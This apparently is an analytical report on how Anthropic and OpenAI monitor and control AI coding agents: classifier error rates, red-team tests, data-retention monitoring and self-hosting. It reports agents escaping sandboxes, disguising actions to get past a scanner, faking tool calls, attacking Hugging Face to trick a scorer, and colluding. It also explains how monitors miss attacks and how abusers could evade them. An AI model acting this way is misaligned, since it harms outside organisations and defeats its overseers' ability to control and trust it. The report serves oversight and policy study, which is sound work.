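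BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much worse results. The test used 128 scenarios that varied in how risky an action was and how much it could affect. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the actions it does send. This is a second-hand account of an experiment with an older model, and invented scenarios don't give the error rate for ordinary work. Still, the results suggest that the 17% figure may not apply to tasks unlike those of Anthropic's employees.

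### The classifier compared with people

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of how many dangerous actions people let through, which approval rates alone don't show. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

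The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Of the commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped six and missed 110, so adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little in this experiment.

The gap between people and the classifier might be smaller outside the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, while real overreach is often ambiguous and might be harder for the classifier to catch. But the gap in the study is large enough that auto mode would probably still outperform the average user.

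Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

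Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would soon be the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Opt-in safeguards help only the people who switch them on, and making auto mode the default removes that weakness for these users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change. It reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and a favourable safety comparison makes the feature easier to sell. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

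### Tests by outside researchers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that tested auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that got through, and Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. In this set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the second set is more convincing than OpenAI's one-day improvement to Operator's monitor because it shows that the fix worked on new attacks.

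Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so the auto mode result mainly shows that the models themselves resisted the attacks.

The effect of a separate reviewer is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review, the equivalent feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, cut the success rate of attacks on that model by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test and notes that a newer version of Auto-review could change the results.

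None of these tests required a hosted runtime, because the classifier is another Claude model that the harness can call from the user's own computer. The results support having developers run safety controls, but they provide little evidence about whether developers should also host the agents. Anthropic's hosted platform has its own "auto" setting, which the published figures don't cover.

### A hypothetical day of alerts

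A low false-alarm rate can still produce more alerts than people can read. Suppose a host checks 10 million agent actions a day, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and a person needs five minutes to review an alert. These three figures are invented, but the monitor's error rates in this example are the ones that Anthropic measured for real actions (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses).

| Hypothetical result for one day | Number |
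|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 830 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 170 |
| False alarms (about 10 million × 0.4%) | About 40,000 |
| Staff needed to review every alert in eight-hour shifts | About 425 |

Only about one alert in 49 would be real, so reviewers would probably start to skim, like programmers who click through permission prompts. If the host used only Anthropic's fast first stage, it would have about 850,000 false alarms to review.

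Auto mode mostly avoids this problem by sending its alerts to Claude instead of a person. When it blocks an action, Claude tries to find a safer way to proceed. Auto mode involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms therefore do little harm, which matters for long jobs. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21% in a job with 60 checked actions and about 91% in a job with 600.

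Developer-run controls work well against mistakes but less well against a misaligned model. If a model tries to get around a safeguard, the developer needs to find out about the attempt as well as block it. Someone therefore has to pick out the few alarming blocked actions from thousands of ordinary ones.

### Monitoring whole sessions

A check on single actions can also miss a plan that the agent carries out in small steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and found behaviour that its earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published them on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model's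 attempt to obtain other systems' solutions, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

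OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It didn't publish the number of replays, the share of actions caught or the false-alarm rate, so the monitor's performance can't be compared with that of Anthropic's classifier.

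The "low-severity" label is also debatable. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it could on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI would know about a circumvention only if the safeguards or the users noticed it.

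OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked an outside company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

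OpenAI asked researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

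The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a message board in the current tests, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, and shut it down |
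| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the security tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were involved |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems started a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

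OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to detect suspicious activity, and the alert concerned its own infrastructure. Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in by itself. An earlier alert, on 27 June, is more revealing because the monitoring tool worked. Staff investigated, found the message board and let the run continue, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still hadn't recognised how significant the agents' communication was in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

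OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated on employees' coding agents, not research tests like these. It has since extended the monitoring and claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That could have been enough time to stop the attack, but only if staff had treated the alert more seriously than the one in June.

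To address this human problem, OpenAI's new procedures aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. In the hypothetical example above, more than 800 false alarms would arrive every half hour, so a rule like this can only work for a small number of serious alerts. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts, so it will need to rank them well, and its staff underestimated the one in June.

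The incident also shows a weakness in session logs. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked, mostly in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately receive. These findings are hard to reconcile from the published accounts. Possibly nobody altered the stored log, but it contained false information from the start. In that case, a host would need evidence from the sandbox as well as the log to find out what happened.

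### Australian government files and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI took much longer to notice another breach. On 18 June, an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, when it reviewed past training incidents because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

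Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents released in Australia in November, reports that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. The access therefore went unnoticed for up to eight weeks, and OpenAI waited at least another four before telling the government. Information Age also reports that the agent had accessed systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had obtained individual medical records.

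OpenAI's real-time oversight failed here, but without its records the company might never have found the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that OpenAI was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations and had about 50 petabytes of data under review. Other incidents may therefore remain undiscovered. The scale of the review also shows that finding misbehaviour in stored records is much harder than checking actions as they happen.

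On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar failures, in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that these evaluations went back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest problems three months or more after they began.

### Would product safeguards have helped?

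OpenAI's main reply is that these were internal tests without the safeguards in its products. It had switched off the systems that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure what the models could do. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks and could use far more computation than its products allow. The incidents therefore can't show how often a customer's agent would behave similarly.

OpenAI supports its reply with experiments it ran after the attack. When it repeated the same kind of test with the harness and instructions from its products, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also ran Auto-review on a set of sessions from the incident, and Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

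These results are plausible, but OpenAI calls them preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed them. The Auto-review check also used records of past sessions, so the agents couldn't react to being blocked. The agents in the real incident were persistent and shared what they learned. If a monitor misses even one such agent, that agent can tell the others how it got through. Customers can also turn off some of these safeguards, as Codex users do when they give the agent full access.

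More importantly, product safeguards wouldn't have fixed the response to the June alert. People investigated the alert but made the wrong decision. A customer-facing service with excellent classifiers could have the same problem if nobody is clearly responsible for stopping an agent.

The incidents are therefore evidence against the simple argument that hosting agents is enough to control them. OpenAI ran the models, the harness, the sandboxes and the logs. It didn't have to negotiate access with customers or respect their confidentiality. It could have read the agents' messages and stopped their work at any time from May onwards. Hosting gives a developer the same technical powers over customers' agents, but the developer still has to assign people to use those powers and be willing to interrupt useful work.

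Both the host and the operator can watch a customer's agent, whereas internal tests lack this second check. It is lost if the operator assumes that the host handles safety, or if the host keeps records that the operator can't read.

### What outsiders can check

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the developers. Only Anthropic has the data behind its classifier's error rates and its comparison of real sessions. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs ran their own tests, but the results described here come from Anthropic's account. OpenAI is the only source for the replay test of its long-running model and for the claim that product safeguards would have caught most of the attack on Hugging Face.

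Independent evidence about the attack itself is stronger. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that it also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Almost everything known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own report. The company deserves some credit for publishing details that reflect badly on it, but outsiders can't tell whether it left anything out.

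METR has since called for independent investigations with a wider scope. According to The Decoder, these would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner. For a hosted runtime, those facts should include when each alert arrived, who received it and how long they took to stop the agent.

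## Can a developer monitor agents without keeping customers' data?

Stored records of training runs helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach. Many business customers don't let a developer keep records like these. Their contracts require zero data retention (ZDR), which means the developer doesn't store prompts or responses after processing them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a monitoring system for these customers. The customer stores the records, and the developer's software searches them for signs of misuse. The developer's staff can't read what the software finds, so the customer has to judge most of the alerts. Neither company offers this arrangement for its hosted agents yet.

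### What separate requests can hide

Developers already monitor customers who have zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's existing systems check each request individually, and Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers even when it doesn't keep the text. But without the text, neither company can compare today's request with last week's.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI in which a user asks about a software weakness in one chat, and about remote access or detection tools in another. People who defend company networks ask such questions every day. But someone planning a break-in could also ask the same combination of questions, to learn how to get in, keep access and avoid notice. The combination gives a reviewer a reason to look, though it doesn't prove bad intent.

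Some attacks depend on repetition. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A check that keeps no record of a user's earlier prompts can't detect this repetition.

Attackers can also split tasks among several AI agents. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that did this while targeting roughly 50 organisations. The attackers kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

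The same problem arises when the agent misbehaves. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. If the customer's harness has dropped the "stop" message from the history it sends, each later request will look like ordinary work.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how retaining data for longer could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. On 9 June it began requiring 30-day retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, especially against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to all models of similar capability, on every platform that offers them.

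Customers with zero-data-retention agreements kept them for older models. To use the new models, they had to turn on retention for at least part of their account, and the API rejected their requests to Fable 5 until they did. Customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud also had to accept retention, though the data stayed with the cloud company. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

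By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. The company also promised not to train models on the data.

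Anthropic predicted in a report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company also called the rule a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. Customers did complain on social media.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the most detailed account of the objections. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Many regulated companies must also limit who sees certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Suppose a law firm uses an agent to review the papers for an unannounced merger. If a classifier flags the session by mistake, a reviewer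 at Anthropic could open it and learn about the merger before investors do. Good security at Anthropic doesn't solve this, because the firm must keep outsiders from reading the papers at all.

For European companies, data storage by the provider is also awkward to approve under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

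Anthropic says it worked on an alternative with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part. Their objections are well documented but don't show what smaller customers wanted or how many companies avoided the new models.

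### Two alternatives within two weeks

OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) criticised "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, though it didn't name Anthropic. OpenAI promised that eligible customers could continue to have zero data retention.

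Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). During those months, Anthropic therefore served some customers without the stored history it had described as necessary for detecting sophisticated misuse. It may have judged that these customers were unlikely to attack anyone, or that it would lose too many of them if it made them wait. Either way, it accepted a customer's identity as a partial substitute for monitoring.

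Anthropic opened an early version to eligible customers on 23 November, which *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as a public beta. It works with Claude on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, while Microsoft's version is still to come. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout in September, and by late November its guide for API customers listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as available.

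### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the software company has set up Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Thieves then steal its API key and use Claude to attack other businesses, spreading the work over many short sessions.

1. **Storage.** Claude answers a request, and Anthropic transfers the prompt and response to storage in the company's own cloud account. It then promptly deletes its temporary copy. The company has to keep the records for 30 days, as under the June rule.
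2. **Keys.** The company holds the encryption key and decides who has access. The scanning software still has to read the text, so the company must let that software use the key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud provider records every operation Anthropic performs with such a key. The company could check this record for any use it doesn't expect.
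3. **Scan.** Automated software reads a rolling window of recent traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz reports that the cloud service runs this software, although Anthropic supplies it.
4. **Alert.** When the software detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The company can feed these into the system it already uses for security alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert, but without the prompts or responses.
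5. **Investigation.** The company's security staff look up the transcripts, find requests that none of its programmers made, and cancel the key. They then report back to Anthropic.

Reports differ on how often the scans run. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans", while Anews' *Anthropic rolls out zero-data-retention option for advanced AI models* (2026), retelling the Bloomberg story, reports a scan every 15 minutes. If Anews is right, an attack could continue for up to 15 minutes before the software could detect it. If 15 minutes is the length of each scan, the wait could be much longer. In both cases the scan happens after Claude has replied, so unlike a check on a single request, it can't block the first harmful action.

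Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. They can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys, and whether to rule out human review by Anthropic. These choices affect which features they can use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers who have zero data retention (ZDR) through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can't submit new batches, the usual way to send many requests at once. On models that require retention, using a customer-managed key also disables structured outputs, which force Claude's answers into a fixed format.

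### How Private Safety Processing differs

OpenAI's design also separates the customer's records from the developer's software. With ZDR, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected activity.

OpenAI states more explicitly that it may use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer, even though its staff never see the content. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can check its own records and share the relevant parts in an appeal. For all customers, however, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them.

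According to its data guide, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers after notifying the customers in writing. It has two fallback arrangements. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure, but its staff don't read it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it. OpenAI does this only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

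| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Can the developer's staff read a flagged session? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes, if they are approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with ZDR | Customer | No, unless the customer shares it |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer | No, unless the customer shares it |
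| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Yes |

### How can customers check these promises?

When OpenAI announced its system, outsiders couldn't test its central claim, that software traces patterns across requests without anyone at OpenAI reading the requests. The Next Web pointed out that they would have to wait for the technical white paper OpenAI had promised for September. OpenAI's data guide now refers customers to that paper for the details of Private Retention. Even if the paper explains the design, customers also need to know that the servers run the software it describes.

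Hardware can provide some of this assurance. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that the machine's administrators can't read. Remote attestation lets the machine produce a signed statement of which program it is running. A customer could compare this statement with a version of the scanner that it or an auditor has inspected, and release the key only if they match.

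This makes the monitor harder to change. Tetali lists software updates among the challenges, along with appeals and incidents. OpenAI improved Operator's prompt-injection monitor in a day, and that speed is much of the appeal of central control. If every customer had to approve each new version before running it, some would still be using the old one when the next attack arrived. If customers approved new versions automatically, the attestation would protect them much less, because an update could change what the scanner sends back.

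OpenAI is also testing a stronger form of privacy called "private inference", which would hide customers' prompts and the model's answers from OpenAI even while its technology processes them. Metz describes this as an alpha test, an early trial. With private inference, any safety check on the content would also have to run inside the protected environment.

### What the developer gives up

Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reviews an alert can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the reviewer works for the customer, which is an improvement for many alerts. If a company has hired a security firm to attack its own network, its staff can recognise the test at once, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic might spend days asking about it.

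A customer is less likely than the developer to recognise a fault in the model. Suppose an agent at a bank uses a password it found in an old file to reach a server it has no reason to use. The bank's analyst changes the password and closes the case. An Anthropic researcher who read the transcript might notice that the model had first disguised its request to get past a scanner, as one of OpenAI's models did. That would matter to every customer, but Anthropic might learn only the category of the alert and that the bank had resolved it. OpenAI could turn its long-running model's misbehaviour into new tests because it knew what the model had done, and a severity rating would not have been enough.

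Customers can choose to send a transcript to the developer, but a bank has little reason to take the legal risk over a fault that caused it no loss. Developers could make this easier by asking customers, in their contracts, to share a redacted transcript whenever the model itself seems to have evaded a safeguard. But redaction takes work, and it may remove the details that explain what happened.

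The new systems may also be worse at finding patterns across companies, such as the price collusion that Chan and colleagues describe. If each operator's records are kept in its own storage under its own key, the developer can't easily compare them. It can count alerts across customers and notice, for example, that ten companies reported stolen credentials in one week. But it would miss collusion that triggered no alert at any company.

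Despite these losses, the developer still designs the scanner, checks individual requests as they arrive, and can stop serving an account. Wells Fargo, one of Anthropic's banking customers, describes the arrangement as a split in which the bank holds the data and Anthropic runs the detection.

### When the customer is careless

A good scanner is of little use to a security team that ignores its alerts. The large banks that helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have staff who handle alerts all day, but a company with 40 employees may send alerts to an inbox that nobody checks at weekends. The smaller company might be safer under the June rule, because an Anthropic reviewer could at least look at a flagged session.

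Even an attentive company may treat an alert as a low priority if its agent is probing strangers' websites without harming the company. Neither developer's announcement sets a deadline for the customer to respond.

A developer could set a deadline for answering alerts, and enforcing it wouldn't require reading anyone's data. For example, it could suspend an API key if the customer hadn't answered a severe alert within an hour. OpenAI's new rule for pausing its own agents works in a similar way. But a false alarm on a Saturday night might stop a legitimate agent until Monday, so such a deadline would suit only the most serious categories of alert.

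### When the customer is the abuser

If the customer is the abuser, they learn from the Safety Case which sessions looked suspicious and can change their methods. They can also tell Anthropic that the activity was an authorised test. Because they control the storage, they may be able to delete records or withdraw the key before a scan. The developer could refuse further requests whenever the scanner can't read the expected records, but a customer who leaves the records in place could still lie about them.

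The developer has to decide whether to act on the signal alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in 1,000 is an abuser, and that in a given month the scanner flags 80% of abusers and 1% of honest customers. Among 1,000 customers, it would flag about ten honest ones and, four times in five, the abuser. If the developer cut off everyone it flagged, it would lose about a dozen honest customers for each abuser it removed.

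Repeated alerts are more informative than a single alert. An abuser has about a 51% chance of setting off the scanner three months in a row (0.8³), while an honest customer has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) if false alarms are independent from month to month. False alarms often won't be independent, because a security firm that triggers the scanner for legitimate reasons in March will probably do so again in April. Waiting for three alerts would also let the abuser continue for three months.

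The developers could settle many of these cases by reading some of the content, and both have kept ways to do so. OpenAI can move a customer to Safety Retention, but must first notify the customer in writing. An abuser would probably then leave, which protects OpenAI's service but may only move the abuse to another developer. According to Anthropic's data guide, Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even with ZDR. The guide doesn't explain how this fits with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which Anthropic is supposed to have no access to flagged text. A customer that has promised its own clients confidentiality should get a clear answer on this before it signs.

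Screening customers beforehand is another defence. Both companies approve ZDR case by case, so an unknown fraudster with a stolen credit card is unlikely to get it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires data retention so that the company can watch for cyber misuse, though organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can still have ZDR. Anthropic also can't learn from screening what an approved company's employees will do. If one employee goes rogue, the alert reaches the employer's security team, which is good unless the employee is on that team. The system offers much less protection against a company whose managers approve of the abuse, such as a firm that spies on its competitors.

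### Hosted agents don't qualify yet

All of this applies mainly to customers who use the model through an API and run their own agents. A hosted runtime also stores the session log, and neither developer has yet included that log in its new system.

According to OpenAI's data guide, zero data retention (ZDR), Private Retention and Safety Retention don't cover the Agents API. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days and the agent's stored state until the customer deletes it. Anthropic stores Claude Managed Agents sessions until the customer deletes them, and doesn't run them for customers who have ZDR through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

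A bank that insists on ZDR therefore can't use the hosted products, even though they would give the developer the most complete view of the agents. Anthropic allows ZDR when a customer uses its own machines to run all of Managed Agents except the model. But this is the older form of ZDR, which excludes Fable and Mythos unless Anthropic makes an exception.

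## What control remains when customers host agents themselves?

During 2026 Anthropic let customers run more of its agent platform themselves, first the sandbox, then Claude Code sessions, and finally the harness, credentials and session log. In December Amazon announced that it would install the Claude model itself in customers' data centres. Each step suited companies whose data or internal systems had to stay inside their own networks, and most steps left Anthropic with less power over the agents. Anthropic has kept its power to refuse requests the longest, because an agent can't continue without the model.

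### May: sandboxes and tunnels

On 19 May 2026 Anthropic released self-hosted sandboxes as a public beta. The harness stays on Anthropic's servers, while the agent's commands run on machines the customer chooses. Anthropic recommends this for data that can't leave a company's network, for internal services with no public address, and for companies with their own compliance and audit rules. Customers also choose the machine's size, which helps with long builds. They don't need their own hardware, since firms such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel rent out suitable sandboxes. Rogo, which sells AI to financial institutions, is building an analyst agent this way to handle its proprietary data.

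Anthropic introduced MCP tunnels on the same day, as a research preview. The customer installs a small gateway that opens one encrypted outbound connection, so the customer's firewall doesn't have to allow any incoming traffic. The agent can then call MCP servers inside the customer's network. A tunnel works even when the sandbox stays at Anthropic, so a company that only needs the agent to reach a private ticket tracker doesn't have to host any of the runtime.

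Anthropic also kept the session log, so its *Reference* lists Managed Agents as ineligible for zero data retention even when the customer supplies the sandbox.

Careless customers can lose protection when they host agents themselves. In the simplest setup that Anthropic describes, a program on the customer's machine runs the agent's commands directly in a working directory, so an agent in a "self-hosted sandbox" may have little separating it from the rest of the machine. A customer who wants a fresh file system or separate network rules for each session has to build a container image and write a script to start it. On Anthropic's servers, every session gets a fresh sandbox without any work by the customer.

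### August: Claude Code sessions

On 6 August Anthropic opened self-hosted environments for Claude Code to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. A programmer starts a session from a browser or phone, and a program on the customer's machines picks it up and starts Claude Code there. Because Claude Code is a harness, both the agent loop and the commands now run inside the customer's network.

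Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* explains why companies in its preview ran sessions on their own compute. Sessions could reach internal databases and package registries without exposing them to the internet. Companies could install their own compilers and tools beforehand and keep source code on infrastructure they controlled. Any code that Claude reads still goes to Anthropic, which stores the transcript so that the programmer can continue on another device. Anthropic doesn't offer self-hosted sessions to organisations with zero data retention.

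Anthropic "strongly" recommends the hosted version for most enterprises, since it leaves them no infrastructure to run. It tells those that self-host to assign engineers to the setup and maintenance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the hosted service, but companies that self-host do have to build the machine image, update the software and keep the sessions running. Anthropic doesn't present the advice as a safety measure, though it probably is one for a company without spare engineers, whose machines might go unpatched for months.

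### November: everything but the model

The private beta of 12 November let customers run the harness, credential store and session log as well. Anthropic explains that agents had taken on more critical work, running unattended on companies' code with access to internal systems. Some teams wanted to run the whole service for such agents in their own environment, and until then they had to build it themselves. Cornelißen adds that the offer will mainly interest companies whose compliance departments don't want an American supplier to store session histories.

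Anthropic has no remote access to the customer's server or its logs, according to Cornelißen's summary of the documentation page *Data and access in self-hosted Claude Managed Agents*. If the build-repair agent starts deleting files, Anthropic can't open the session log or tell the harness to stop. The customer must also secure the server, install updates and watch for unusual activity. Help Net Security reports that customers can export the log to their existing monitoring tools, which should help companies whose staff watch those tools.

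Anthropic still has some influence because it wrote the software. The self-hosted version keeps the agent loop and the stored credentials outside the sandbox, as the hosted one does. Cornelißen, citing Anthropic's *Differences from the hosted service*, reports that agents also can't use MCP servers, git hosts or web tools until the customer adds them to a list of permitted addresses. Reviewers in April found that the hosted service gave sandboxes unrestricted internet access by default, so a self-hosting customer may start with tighter settings.

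Defaults like these protect careless operators without anyone at Anthropic watching. But the customer can change them, and improvements arrive only when the customer installs an update. Anthropic also can't isolate the agent, because the agent's shell has all the rights of the program that runs it. Only the customer's container or virtual machine keeps the agent away from everything else.

The self-hosted version also lacks some features, including scheduled runs, and restricts how several agents can work together. A company that wanted its agent to check the build every night would have to start the job with its own scheduler.

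### What still reaches Anthropic

Suppose the software company runs the build-repair agent entirely on its own machines and sends model requests to Anthropic's API. As with any agent that uses the API, each request contains the conversation so far. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) describes this conversation as the agent's entire working memory. The list of permitted addresses restricts where the agent can connect but not what it sends to the model. If the agent prints a configuration file that contains a password, the password goes to Anthropic, even though the company keeps its credential store in-house.

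Every request also carries a session identifier, an agent identifier and an environment identifier. Vonk reports that these contain no names or content but do encode when the customer's server created them. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage, and the customer can't switch them off.

These identifiers could matter for safety. Anthropic previously had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, but customers who run its server now automatically send the information needed to do so. A monitor at Anthropic could follow the build agent through the night, or compare tonight's work with last month's, without Anthropic hosting the agent. But Anthropic would need to keep some record of the earlier requests, which ZDR largely prevents.

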